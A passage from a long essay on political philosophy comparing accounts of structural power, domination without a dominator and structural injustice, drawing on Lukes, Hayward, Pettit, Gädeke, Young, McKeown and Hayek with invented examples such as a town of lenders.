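Their main example is the shortage of decent, affordable housing for poor and black residents of older American cities. Lukes counts a landlord who turns away black tenants as powerful, along with an official who could challenge an unfair zoning rule but doesn't, even if the official has never noticed the problem. But suppose thousands of families move to the suburbs and the city loses the taxes it needs. The people left behind are worse off, but none of these families could control the result. To the extent that such moves caused the shortage, Lukes would explain it by structure and not by power.

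Hayward answers with the history of American mortgages. From the New Deal era to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages on close to a third of new housing in the United States. Less than 2% of these loans went to African Americans. The agency gave favourable ratings only to segregated neighbourhoods and recommended covenants that kept black buyers out. Lukes's definition fits this period well, because particular officials designed the insurance programme and could have designed it differently.

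But the programme also created a large group of white homeowners whose wealth depended on the value of houses in segregated neighbourhoods. This gave them a reason to protect those neighbourhoods, whatever they thought of the original policy. Hayward writes that by 2008 government agencies no longer discriminated in mortgage lending, but the inequality continued. The arrangement no longer depended on the identifiable people who had built it. Suburbs made their own decisions about land and spent their taxes on their own residents, so anyone who could afford to live there had good reasons to avoid sharing the city's problems.

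She also argues from ordinary cases of power. A discriminating landlord removes some of his rejected applicants' housing options and makes others more expensive, though he doesn't determine where they live. A zoning law that bans blocks of flats does the same. If the landlord's effect is power, it seems arbitrary to deny that the law's effect is too. She would apply the word to serious, unequal limits on freedom that people have created and could change.

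Lukes doesn't see why anyone has to call these limits power in order to study or oppose them. He also worries that the wider usage would help powerful people blame the system. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first to respond. Yet a sheriff in Michigan, whose governor had asked him to wait for a formal request before sending supplies and a rescue team, ignored the governor. He had seen people dying on television. Both men faced rules about who was supposed to act, and only one of them treated the rules as a reason to wait. (Sending soldiers into a city without a governor's consent is admittedly a bigger step than sending a rescue team.)

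Hayward accepts that talk of structure can become an excuse, but replies that talk of agents can too. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout defended dividing cities into many small municipalities, arguing that residents could choose their taxes and services by moving. A modern follower of his could conclude that nothing was wrong with the resulting inequality because nobody had intended it. Under Hayward's definition, he would still have to explain why people should put up with it.

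### The farmer and the tractor

Hayward and Lukes end with a scene from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939). A tractor driver is about to knock down a tenant farmer's house, and the farmer threatens to shoot him. The driver says that if he refused, he would lose his job and another man would do the work. The order came from the bank, so the farmer talks of going after its president and directors. But the driver has heard that the bank gets its own orders from the East to make the land show a profit or close, and he tells the farmer, "Maybe there's nobody to shoot."

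Hayward and Lukes don't judge this scene themselves, but one can apply each of their definitions to it. On Lukes's definition, the farmer would ask who along the chain could have acted differently. The driver could refuse, but he would lose his job and the house would probably come down anyway. He may still have some power over the farmer. In *Power*, Lukes allowed that two people can both exercise power over a third when either would have been enough to produce the result, and a driver with a ready replacement is in a similar position. The bank's president might be able to delay the eviction, and the people in the East might be able to accept a lower profit. Each of them may have some power over the farmer, and those with the most are probably far away.

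The driver knows little, and his information about the East comes from some "fellow." The people at the bank have an obvious interest in saying that they have no choice, and if the farmer believes the story without checking it, he may be excusing someone who had one.

Under Hayward's definition, we look first at the rules. The law lets the owner evict a tenant, the bank's creditors reward it for evictions, and the farmer has nowhere else to go. People created these severe limits on his freedom and could change them. In 1933, for example, Minnesota passed a law that let courts postpone foreclosures, although this helped farmers with mortgages more than tenants. So on her account the farmer is subject to power whether or not he ever finds the man responsible. This explains why shooting anyone would be useless as well as wrong, but it is less helpful for working out who should answer to him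 now.

If nobody in the chain had a choice, Lukes would have to say that nobody has power over the farmer. This is hard to accept when somebody is driving a tractor through his house. Lukes could reply that a tornado would destroy the house just as thoroughly, and nobody calls a tornado politically powerful. But the cases differ because people can repeal a law.

Lukes can accommodate that too, because he concedes in the dialogue that people who could help remedy a problem are powerful to that extent, even if they didn't cause it. The legislators who could protect tenants therefore have power over the farmer. Both definitions now lead to the same legislators, so the disagreement looks smaller.

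The question remains for cases where a remedy would require many people who don't yet form a group. Lukes wrote in 1974 that a group exercises power only if its members could have combined or organised to act differently. Twelve lenders could easily meet to do this. Several million suburban homeowners could organise in principle, but it might take them decades, and most would have no reason to try. Lukes doesn't say how hard organising can be before people no longer count as able to act differently. The harder it is, the more likely a case is to fall outside his definition, and such cases are often the most entrenched.

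### Relations that create the actors

Hayward's mortgage programme limited people's choices and also turned tenants into homeowners with new interests to defend. In *Power in International Politics*, Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall (2005) distinguished power that actors exercise over each other from power in the relations that make them what they are.

Actors can exercise power directly, as when one state threatens another, or indirectly through institutions, as when the founders of an international body write voting rules that still favour them decades later. In both cases, we can describe the actors first and then ask what they do to each other.

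One can't do this with a master and a slave, because neither position exists without the other. The relation gives them different abilities and may also affect what they want and how they see themselves. Barnett and Duvall call this structural power. They add a looser kind, productive power, in which shared ways of speaking and thinking create categories of people or states. Once governments start to talk about "rogue states", for example, others may treat the ordinary actions of a state in that category as threats.

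When a lender in the invented town turns down an application, two parties interact. But the position of "household without a credit record" exonly exists because lenders keep records and use them to make decisions. The same family could have lived in the town before scoring began without this disadvantage. This distinction between an interaction and a position helps explain how the forty families can be better off without exercising any power over their neighbours.

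Researchers who use Barnett and Duvall's categories risk finding power everywhere. The roles of parent and child also exist only in relation to each other, and every society sorts people into positions. To criticise an arrangement, a researcher therefore needs further conditions, such as Hayward's requirement that the limits on people be serious, unequal and possible to change.

### What depends on the definition

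The definition of power affects where a researcher looks for it. In the lenders' town, Dahl would read the council's minutes, which may contain no dispute about credit. Bachrach and Baratz would look for complaints that somebody had kept off the agenda. Lukes might also ask whether the 360 excluded families blame themselves for having no record, and whether the lenders could have agreed on another way to score them. Hayward would study the scoring rule and the laws that allow it, even if the lenders had no realistic alternative.

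It also affects whom one may blame. For Lukes, part of the point of finding power is to find out who is responsible, so a person without power over an outcome has an excuse. Hayward separates blame from what the philosopher Iris Marion Young called political responsibility, a duty to help change an unjust arrangement that one's own ordinary actions help to sustain. The suburban family did nothing wrong by moving, but it shares this duty with its neighbours. Lukes accepts political responsibility as well, though he mostly discusses it for people who hold office or some other strategic position. (Whether the people under the arrangement can also complain of domination is a further question, since a person can lack power without being in anyone else's.)

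*Agency and structure* (2008) treats the choice between these vocabularies as partly practical, depending on the question and on how one wants to assign responsibility. It also argues that descriptions in terms of agents and of structures needn't contradict each other. In *Re-structuring Power*, Bates (2010) argues that neither Lukes nor Hayward fully explains how power exists in both structure and agency, and that each framework therefore fails to explain some real cases.

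Hayward's wider definition is the better starting point for studying entrenched power without identifiable beneficiaries. Under Lukes's definition, an investigator who can't find a responsible agent has to conclude that there was no power to investigate, even if the responsible people are just good at hiding. But the wider definition also makes it easy for an investigator to stop too early, by describing the rules without asking who could change them. In the lenders' town, the twelve lenders could change them together, and if they know this and still refuse, even Lukes would say they have power over the 360 families.

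## Can people be dominated when nobody dominates them?

A slave with a kind master might work where he likes, keep what he earns and marry whom he chooses, without anyone interfering. He still isn't free, because he can do these things only as long as his master lets him. The Romans contrasted the slave, who depended on the will of a *dominus* (master), with the free citizen, who didn't. Since the 1990s, philosophers known as neo-republicans have built a theory of freedom on this contrast. They call the slave's condition domination, and they think it makes him unfree even if the master never uses his power.

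Everyone who wants a loan in the mayor's town is in a milder version of this condition. Even a family that has had its loan every year for decades has to avoid annoying him. In the lenders' town, the 360 families without credit records don't have to please anyone, but they still can't borrow. They clearly lack something, but philosophers would disagree about whether they are dominated.

### Why only agents can dominate, according to neo-republicans

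The neo-republican argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Domination is subjection to an unconstrained power to interfere in one's choices.
2. Only agents (individuals, or groups organised to act together) can hold such a power.
3. Laws, markets and customs can therefore enable people to dominate others, but they can't dominate anyone themselves.

In *Domination and Subordination*, a paper for a New York University colloquium, Pettit (2026) describes interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a worse one (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or threatening to do any of these. In his example, an employer can fire workers for speaking out about the government. Even if the employer lets them say what they like at election time, they are speaking by permission. Domination becomes clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such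 as speaking, moving house or making contracts. Pettit thinks people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

The second premise rests on the idea that a power to interfere at will requires a will. Orlando Lazar, in *Up Close and Personal*, illustrates this with a case in which a kidnapper forces a man at gunpoint to guard a prisoner. The guard doesn't dominate the prisoner, because he has no choice. Both are subject to the kidnapper's will. Pettit adds that an agent has this power only if it knows it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) observes that bad weather can ruin people's lives but dominates them only metaphorically.

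Frank Lovett, another leading neo-republican, thinks institutions play only a supporting part in domination. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, illustrates Lovett's view with a state that abolishes slavery while a former owner keeps enough power to control a former slave. For Lovett, their relationship has not fundamentally changed, because the law had strengthened the owner's power but the domination was always between the two of them.

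### The mugger in the park

In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) finds a problem with the first premise. A man in a park is carrying a gun. If the ability to interfere is enough for domination, he dominates everyone within range, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, then domination means the same as interference, and a kind master who doesn't interfere with his slave doesn't dominate him. Pettit requires that the gunman be aware of his power over a person, which excludes some bystanders, but Gädeke thinks the dilemma remains.

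Her solution is to distinguish two kinds of ability. An ordinary mugger's ability is opportunistic. It depends on luck and disappears when somebody comes to help. A slaveholder's ability is robust, because laws and customs support it regardless of who is nearby. Only the robust kind counts as domination. Suppose the park is in a society where people tolerate the mugging of women. The gunman dominates the women he has noticed. He could rob the men just as easily, but he doesn't dominate them, because the authorities would punish him for robbing them. In an equal society, he would still be a danger to everyone, but he wouldn't dominate anyone.

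On Gädeke's account, even domination between two people involves many others. A gunman who mugs women relies on everyone who accepts that women get mugged. Gädeke calls these people peripheral agents. They don't dominate his victims themselves, but without them his power would be only opportunistic.

Suppose a woman in this society lives and works only with other women, so that no man is in a position to interfere with her. According to Gädeke, Pettit would say that she risks domination but doesn't yet suffer it. Gädeke thinks she already suffers "systemic domination", even without a master, because the society's norms give her a lower standing and she has no say in them. For Gädeke, the system's power comes entirely from the countless people whose daily behaviour keeps the norms going.

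Illegal slavery is a difficult case for such theories. Blunt raises it against Henry Richardson and James Bohman, who had argued that domination requires the support of recognised institutions. A trafficker who holds a migrant in debt bondage has no such support, yet the migrant's condition hardly differs from a slave's. Gädeke can handle the case better because she also counts informal norms. When a kidnapping lasts a long time, she would ask why the neighbours noticed nothing and the police didn't respond. The answers may well show that people didn't care much about the victim. But sometimes the kidnapper has just hidden his victim well, and it would be strange to say that this victim isn't dominated.

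### Customs, laws and markets as masters

Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, rejects the second premise. He argues that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and that labour law dominates the worker. He thinks a theory of domination between pairs of people misdescribes even the standard cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that such a theory leaves no essential difference between a slaveholder and a robber in an alley, since both have uncontrolled power to interfere. But only the slaveholder claims a right to obedience, and society accepts that claim. Hasan even says that slavery would have been mere force, not domination, if nobody had ever regarded slaveholders' power as legitimate in any way.

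The encyclopedia also describes several arguments based on work and markets. The "labor republicans" of nineteenth-century America pointed out that a few people owned the land and the tools, so everyone else had to find a boss. A worker between jobs isn't free to remain without a boss, and no particular employer can be the reason, because he doesn't have one yet. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination.

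William Clare Roberts finds a more impersonal form of domination in Karl Marx. A producer in a competitive market has to consider what is profitable in every decision, just as a slave has to consider what his master wants. If she doesn't maximise her profits, competitors who do will drive her out of business, whatever she would prefer to make. She can challenge them with a better or cheaper product, but that only keeps the market going. On this reading of Marx, people can't contest the market any more than they can contest a tyrant.

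People can also pass on norms without intending to dominate anyone. Sharon Krause recalls her mother telling her to take smaller, more "ladylike" steps. Krause's mother was enforcing an idea about women that may well have dominated her too.

These constraints are real and can last a long time without anyone planning them, but it is less clear that they are domination. The slave's complaint was that he depended on his master's kindness, which might end. Nobody depends on a market's kindness, because it has none. A follower of Marx might answer that this makes the market worse, because one can at least plead with a master. If so, the market is bad for a different reason, and a different name for it might be clearer.

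### A prison that nobody planned

Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage*, gives structures a larger role without treating them as dominators. In his example, a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. If he would have treated another man the same way, this is only domination of one person by another. But if somebody has been pushing only women into pits, the man's power over her is part of a pattern. Vrousalis calls whoever or whatever maintains such a pattern a regulator, which could be a person, an office, a state or a norm that people have absorbed.

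Structural domination therefore involves someone who dominates, someone who is dominated, and a regulator. Vrousalis compares the regulator to the roof of a cathedral, which lets the walls support each other but isn't a wall. In his view, anyone who says that structures dominate has confused what gives people a power with the people who have it.

Vrousalis also argues that dominators don't need a common plan. His imaginary Catallaxy Prison has 990 prisoners and ten guards. A few prisoners squeeze out through gaps in their cells and become guards, but there are never many gaps, and guards always remain at about 1% of the population. Nobody designed the prison to work this way. Each guard benefits from keeping the prisoners locked up and can do his job without intending to do it together with anyone else. In a second version, everyone elects a warden to improve life for guards and prisoners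 alike, but the proportion doesn't change. Vrousalis thinks capitalism in a democracy works like this second prison.

The prison shows that domination doesn't need a conspiracy, and that a vote won't necessarily end it. But every prisoner has guards who can order him about. The forty families in the lenders' town benefit from their position, as the guards do, but they can't tell the other 360 what to do. The closest thing that town has to a guard is a lender, whose only power is to refuse a loan.

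### If everyone is dominated

A theory of domination fails if it implies that everybody is always dominated, because nobody can reasonably complain about something unavoidable. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination". Keith Dowding pointed out a version of it that neo-republicans face. Whatever a person wants to do, some group of other people could stop him if they joined forces, so if being able to stop him is enough to dominate him, everyone is always dominated.

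Lovett replies with the idea of a latent team, a group whose members have already worked out how to act together or are just about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. The students in a lecture hall could drive out their professor, but no student has reason to think that the others would join in, so the professor can ignore the possibility. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet has to take the risk of being driven out seriously. Any diner who tells him to leave can expect support from the staff and the other diners, even though they have never discussed it.

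Pettit makes a similar distinction between a group that already has the power to interfere and one that might form later. In his example, a person walks into a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate this person if each knows that the others would back him up, but not yet if they are unaware of that support. Pettit also distinguishes groups that can make new plans from teams that have only a few ready-made ones. Drivers avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but they have no plan for attacking cyclists together, so as a group they don't dominate cyclists.

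The twelve lenders don't seem to be a latent team. Each can predict that the others will turn down a family without a record, but they have no shared goal, and a lender doesn't need the others' support to refuse a loan. They would be much more like the diners if they had an understanding that they would punish any lender who lent to such a family.

Structural theories have their own version of the problem, since everyone lives under norms they didn't choose. Gädeke answers that a system dominates only if it systematically gives power to some people and takes it from others. Grammar usually doesn't, because every speaker can help change it. Roberts's Marx seems less able to give this answer, because competition forces factory owners to maximise profits too, so the market would seem to dominate them as well as their cleaners. Perhaps it does, but domination that the owners share can't explain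 what is wrong with the cleaners' position in particular.

### Is the structure the wrong, or its cause?

Gourevitch also argued that every Roman citizen dominated every slave, because citizens defended the laws on slavery and caught runaways. He thinks everyone who owns productive property dominates every worker in the same way.

Lazar agrees with the opponents of *Up Close and Personal* that structures deserve more attention than neo-republicans have given them, but he thinks Gourevitch counts too many people as dominators. It isn't clear why Gourevitch includes owners but not others who help to keep the system going, such as a think-tank employee who defends free markets or a worker who respects property law. Lazar would say that all these people help to cause domination, but that the domination itself occurs between a worker and a boss, who can change the worker's hours or fire him without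 having to answer to him. For Lazar, the structure is bad because it pushes nearly everyone into relationships like this, and that is enough reason to change it, even radically.

This solution is attractive because it explains both what is wrong and where to fix it. But it only works where the structure puts people under a master. Some of the 360 families may borrow from a loan shark or work for one of the forty on bad terms, and Lazar's account would then apply. A family that can't open a shop and just stays poor hasn't come under a master, and on his account it isn't clear that anyone has dominated it.

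### Rules instead of whims

Lovett's early work suggests that making power impersonal can be a remedy for domination. He argued that power is arbitrary unless it is reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. Suppose one group has far more power than the others and uses it as it likes. The others are too weak to challenge its position, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The group agrees, since the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett thinks this reduces domination, even though the group keeps all its privileges.

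He has a point, because people who live under known rules can plan ahead and don't have to flatter anyone. The lenders' town does rather well by Pettit's own standard, since a family there can look any lender in the eye. Unlike a family living under the mayor, it can also criticise the council, support any candidate or marry into any family without affecting its credit score.

Lovett accepted that, by this reasoning, racial segregation in the American South and apartheid in South Africa might have stopped being systems of domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, though they would still have been oppressive for other reasons. Critics can reply that such rules would limit each white person's discretion but leave white people as a group free to write them. Suppose a new law allows a man to put his neighbour in the stocks but not to whip him. The man no longer decides alone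 how to treat his neighbour, which is an improvement. But if only people like him had a say in the law, the neighbour is still subject to their will.

Pettit's 2026 paper helps to separate these two problems. A state that has to treat like cases alike has lost what he calls discriminatory power, the power to pick on individuals. It may still have discretionary power, the freedom to choose whatever uniform laws it likes. Citizens need a roughly equal share in controlling the state to remove that power. Pettit proposes a test for this. If the government decides to build a prison near someone's home, that person should have good reason to think it was just tough luck, and that the decision could have gone the same way without any hostility towards him.

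Pettit designed this test for governments, but we can also apply it to the lenders. The 360 families have good reason to believe that nobody is hostile to them. But they had no part in choosing the scoring rule, and the same families lose every time, so it is hard for them to accept their losses as bad luck. Rules can therefore remove a good deal of domination, but how much depends on who can change them.

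### The escaped slave, the baker and the warehouse worker

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts Gädeke's mugger into a harder case. In the American South before the Civil War, a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slaveholder and could easily beat him to death. Pettit holds that even someone with little general power can dominate another person when a chance arises, as a mugger does. He would presumably say that the robber dominates the slaveholder for a few minutes. For Gädeke, the robber only has an opportunity and is still dominated himself, because the law treats him as property and will help recapture him, while the slaveholder can go home and call for help.

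Pettit can accept all of that. He could say that the slave-catchers and their supporters are at least a latent team that dominates the robber far more seriously than the robber dominates anyone. This is consistent, but it applies the word "domination" to both a robbery and slavery. Gädeke's narrower use seems better for describing a society, because it immediately shows whose power will outlast the robbery. The case doesn't show that the institution of slavery dominates anyone by itself, though, since its power over the robber depends on people who are ready to chase him.

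Now suppose a baker's profits are so small that raising wages would bankrupt her. Lazar describes critics who conclude that bosses like her aren't dominators, because market pressure leaves them no choice. These critics may be right about wages. The baker is under threat, like the guard with a gun at his back, but nobody is making the threat. Her competitors are under the same pressure, and each of her customers just wants cheap bread.

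But the baker still chooses who works on Sundays, whom to dismiss when sales fall and how to speak to her staff. Lazar notes that managers often have this sort of discretion over pace, dress and attitude. Vrousalis adds that a constrained dominator is still a dominator, as with prison guards, who also have to do what their position requires. So the baker dominates her workers in some matters but not others. Someone who insists that domination needs a dominator has to describe the workers' complaint about wages as something other than domination. Marx, as Roberts reads him, would say that the market dominates them. Both would presumably seek a remedy that affects all bakeries at once, such as a minimum wage.

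The encyclopedia cites the economist Yanis Varoufakis on warehouses where software assigns the work and sets its own standards of efficiency. Workers who fall short lose paid hours or their jobs, and they typically can't contest the result. A company owns the software and could switch it off, change the targets or let workers appeal. If the company knows this, it dominates the workers through the program, much as the mayor would through a scoring formula, even though the case looks like domination without a dominator.

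The program itself probably doesn't dominate the workers in Pettit's sense, because he requires a dominator to be an agent and to be aware of its power. His 2026 paper counts a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Some agents, such as a team of lifeguards, have only a limited set of ready-made responses. Pettit doesn't discuss software, but a program that tracks each worker's pace and cuts the hours of the slow ones seems to fit this description. There is little reason, however, to think that a scheduling program is aware of anything.

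Lovett's early view gives a mixed result. A published target that applies to everyone could be an improvement on a foreman who has favourites. But if the software changes the target overnight without explanation, the target isn't a rule that everyone knows about, and the worker is no better protected than before. Managers may also be able to override the program whenever they like, and so keep their discretion.

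### Digital domination and complaints without an offender

Philosophers have recently begun to ask similar questions about the internet. According to the encyclopedia, Bernd Hoeksema (2023) argues that understanding domination online requires a structural account rather than one about individual agents. An invented example shows the appeal of this view. An online marketplace ranks its sellers with a program, which comes to place those with fast delivery higher because customers prefer them. A potter on a remote island drops to the fortieth page and loses her business. Nobody at the company has heard of her or meant to exclude sellers on islands.

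Pettit's requirement of awareness makes this case difficult. If the company doesn't know what its program does to islands, it may not count as dominating the potter until somebody complains. The company would then have a reason not to investigate. Pettit could answer that the company knows it controls the rankings, and that this is enough. Lazar notes that Pettit's earlier work counts the distant owners of a large corporation as dominating workers whom they know only as numbers. On this looser reading, neo-republicans can deal with most digital cases, because most platforms have an owner. They would have more trouble if the rankings came from many companies' programs reacting to each other.

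Even then, Pettit wouldn't tell the potter that she has nothing to complain about. He accepts that new technology can make people's hard-earned skills worthless without anyone intending it. People in this position may lack the means to exercise their basic liberties, and others may take advantage of them. They have a complaint against the state, because it can put things right, even if it did nothing to cause the problem. Pettit doesn't think a complaint needs an offender, and he warns that looking for one can distract people from rebuilding their institutions. (Whether those who benefit owe anything is a separate question.)

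The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering in this paper, thinks the basic wrong is inferiority to another person, not exposure to someone's will. Inferiority can include having less power than others or getting less respect for no good reason, which sounds closer to the 360 families' situation. But on Pettit's reading of Kolodny, it exists only between individuals in real relationships who are aware of it, so inferiority is even harder to attribute to an institution. Pettit also objects that goodwill could remove this wrong. In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald could stop treating his wife Nora as an inferior and still have legal power over her.

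Pettit and Gädeke therefore disagree less than they seem to. Pettit can object to the lenders' town without saying that anything there dominates the 360 families, and Gädeke can say that it dominates them without supposing that a scoring rule has a will. They still differ about what the families lack. Pettit's answer is mainly resources and protection, which a good government could supply, while Gädeke's would be a say in the norms that set their standing. Her answer makes the town's politics matter more than its banking. If 360 of the 400 households can vote to make lenders count rent payments as credit history, and the lenders would have to obey, the families are unlucky but hardly dominated. But if the rule never changes even though they have the votes, it is much harder to call them merely poor.

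## Benefiting without ruling

The forty families in the lenders' town benefit from a scoring rule that they didn't write and can't change. A neighbour who can't get a loan might suspect them of keeping the rule in place, or think they owe him something even if they played no part in it. Whether either complaint is justified depends on what kind of beneficiaries the families are, and people use "no identifiable beneficiaries" to describe at least five different situations.

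### Five situations that sound the same

Sometimes nobody gains. Suppose twenty fishing boats share a bay, and each skipper wants to reach the fish before the others, so they sail at five in the morning, then at four, then at three. They land the same catch and sell it at the same price, but they are all more tired. A skipper who went back to sailing at five would find the fish gone. This is a competitive trap. Pure examples are rarer than they seem. If the skippers had competed by buying bigger engines, for instance, the engine dealer would have gained.

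Sometimes each person's gain is too small to notice. A new road past a hamlet of thirty houses saves ninety seconds on each of eight million trips a year. That adds up to 200,000 hours, but no driver saves enough time on a trip to feel grateful to the hamlet.

Gains can also belong to a position whose occupants change. For example, a hospital gives its longest-serving nurses first choice of shifts. These nurses can be identified today, but in thirty years they will be different people, and the rule may be the same. They are positional beneficiaries, meaning that they gain because of the position they hold, whether or not they made the rule, want it or could change it.

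The people who benefit may also be hidden. For example, one man might own eleven companies through a chain of trusts, and those companies might own all the flats on one street. If they all raise the rent in the same month, the tenants may blame the market because they don't know the companies have one owner.

Everyone may also know who benefits from a rule, even though that person has no say over it. For example, a law might protect the bats that roost along a stretch of coast. Nobody can build there, so the only existing hotel doubles its prices. The hotelier never asked for the law and can't repeal it.

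Only the skippers' trap has no beneficiaries. The drivers and the nurses gain, and the hotelier visibly does too, but none of them runs the arrangement they gain from. On the street with the flats, somebody both gains and decides, so calling it "the market" is a mistake. The forty families resemble both the nurses and the hotelier. But nearly every nurse who stays long enough gets her turn to benefit, whereas the forty families can pass their advantage on to their children.

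The situations can also turn into one another. If the hotelier starts paying for a new bat survey whenever the council discusses building, his benefit no longer comes only from luck.

### Sandy looks for a flat

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, tells the best-known story of someone who suffers an injustice that nobody in particular has committed. Sandy is a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A developer has bought her building in the city and plans to turn it into condominiums. She doesn't mind much at first, because the building is falling apart and she commutes more than three hours a day by bus. But she can't afford the few flats near the mall, and the cheaper suburban ones are mostly on the far side of the city.

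An agent goes out of his way to help her. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom flat a forty-five-minute drive from her job and spends her savings on a down payment for a car. Then the landlord asks for three months' rent as a deposit, which is usual there. She doesn't have it, and she may soon be homeless.

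A city with a healthy market economy and little non-profit housing will predictably have too few decent flats that people like Sandy can afford, so Young doesn't put Sandy's situation down to bad luck. She doesn't think Sandy is at fault either, since Sandy has a steady job and follows the rules. The shortage comes from the ordinary behaviour of renters, buyers, mortgage lenders, developers, planners and many others. Some of this behaviour reinforces itself. People move to the suburbs because they expect them to be safer and more comfortable. The suburbs then get better schools and shops while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money, and the expectation comes true. Planners' old decisions also still matter because the motorways and railway lines are where they put them.

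Presumably nobody wants families to skimp on food and dental care to pay the rent. Young borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's term "counter-finalities" for collective results that nobody intends and that may go against what the people producing them wanted. But Sandy's case differs from the skippers' trap because some people benefit. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) retells her case and treats her insecurity as especially unjust in a rich society where others benefit from the practices behind it. Those others include well-off people who buy flats in renovated city buildings. They may know that purchases like theirs push out poorer tenants, but none of them can say that her own purchase made Sandy's landlord sell.

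Sandy's landlord could have refused to sell or helped her find somewhere else to live. Young argues that landlords aren't expected to do either under existing laws and customs, and that expecting it would already be a structural change. She does blame people for specific wrongs, such as landlords who neglect their buildings, so Sandy's landlord deserves some blame if he let the building fall apart. But the neglect isn't what may leave her homeless, and a landlord who did nothing wrong could have sold to the same developer.

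### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

The political theorist Maeve McKeown thinks this account is too gentle with the powerful. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), she argues that interests come with social positions. A landlord has an interest in high rents, as a capitalist has an interest in profits. Landlords gain from rents that poor people can't pay, though not from homelessness itself. Their position makes some choices expensive but none impossible, so they can still charge less.

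Sandy has less room to act. If she campaigned for tenants' rights, she might become known as a difficult tenant and then get a bad reference. The landlord's power over her also depends on courts that will order an eviction and police who will carry it out.

McKeown divides structural injustice into three kinds:

- It is pure when nobody intends or could foresee it and no agent has the capacity to remedy it.
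- It is avoidable when people can foresee it and some agents could remedy it, but they fail to.
- It is deliberate when powerful agents could remedy it but keep it going because they benefit.

She counts the housing shortage as avoidable, citing Matthew Desmond's study of evictions in Milwaukee. In American housing courts, 90% of landlords have a lawyer, compared with 10% of tenants. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86% of its cases between 2005 and 2008. That figure alone doesn't show how many families would have kept their homes without a lawyer, but it makes it hard for a government to claim that nothing can be done. Her example of deliberate injustice is the sweatshop. In her account, multinational clothing companies lobby governments and write weak standards for themselves to keep labour cheap.

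McKeown doubts that pure cases exist. Her most likely candidate is climate change, because stopping it might mean giving up an economic system that depends on growth, and no existing agent can do that. But people have foreseen climate change for decades, so it doesn't meet her definition of a pure case. If no agent can remedy it, it isn't an avoidable or deliberate injustice either. Her scheme therefore has no category for a harm that people foresee but no agent can remedy. The simplest fix would be to drop foresight from the definition and call an injustice pure whenever no agent could remedy it.

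Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown takes the meaning of "injustice" for granted and doesn't analyse intention enough, although deliberate injustice depends on intention. For example, members of a landlords' association may oppose legal aid because they want tenants to stay weak, or only because they want to avoid the tax that would pay for the lawyers, but the tenants lose their lawyers in either case.

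It also matters which agents have the capacity to remedy an injustice. One landlord who lowers his rent helps one tenant but doesn't reduce the shortage, just as one generous lender barely changes lending in the town. The injustice in housing is therefore more avoidable for a government, and perhaps for landlords acting together, than for any single landlord. Likewise, the exclusion of the 360 families without credit records is avoidable because a legislature or all twelve lenders together could end it. It would become deliberate if the lenders blocked a change to protect what they gain from the exclusion.

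### Hayek and the moral stone

In October 1971, delegates to a synod of Catholic bishops were moving towards the view that the Church should broaden its idea of sin to include "structural" injustice. Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, cites a news report of this to introduce a puzzle about how an injustice relates to anyone's wrongdoing. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that there is no injustice without wrongdoing.

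In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek treated justice as an attribute of human conduct. People act unjustly when they break a contract or steal. But who ends up with what in a market results from countless separate trades, and nobody chooses it. Hayek concluded that the overall distribution can't be just or unjust, because "there can be no distributive justice where no one distributes" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*). He considered "social justice" nonsense rather than a mistake, and compared the phrase to "a moral stone", according to Tomasi's *Free Market Fairness*.

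There can still be good reason to help. The encyclopedia doesn't mention Sandy, but it compares this sort of problem to a cleft palate. Inflicting one on a child would be a terrible injustice. A child born with one has suffered no injustice, but surgeons still have an excellent reason to operate. Hayek similarly supported a safety net as a response to suffering.

Hayek also feared what people might do in the name of justice. An official who corrected market results whenever they looked undeserved, whom the encyclopedia calls a "merit czar", would need wide discretion over other people's money. If Hayek is right, people who try to remedy power that no one directs may end up giving an official the power to rule.

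The usual reply is that an unintended effect can still be foreseeable and correctable. Anyone who studies the city can predict that many people in Sandy's position will lose their flats, even though nobody could have predicted that she in particular would. Once lawmakers know this and have a remedy, leaving the rules alone is conduct, and Hayek agreed that conduct can be unjust.

He came close to accepting this. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 84*, he would have called an allocation just or unjust if people could predict the alternatives, knew how to bring them about, and had someone with enough authority to do it. He thought a market order didn't meet these conditions. That seems right if the aim is to give each person exactly what he deserves, but much less obvious if the aim is to give more families access to a bank.

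Some of Hayek's admirers have also moved in this direction. Haeffele and Storr think a thorough critique of social justice has to deal with rules that predictably favour some groups over others. Levy, in *Social Injustice and Spontaneous Orders*, agrees with Hayek that the core of justice is how people treat each other, such as whether they pay their debts, but argues that he was wrong to stop there, because an order nobody planned can still be open to moral judgement. Hayek seems to have thought that social justice meant handing out money to particular people or interest groups after the event. Levy points out that universal social insurance doesn't do this. Nor would a law that makes lenders count rent payments as credit history, since no official would decide who deserves a loan.

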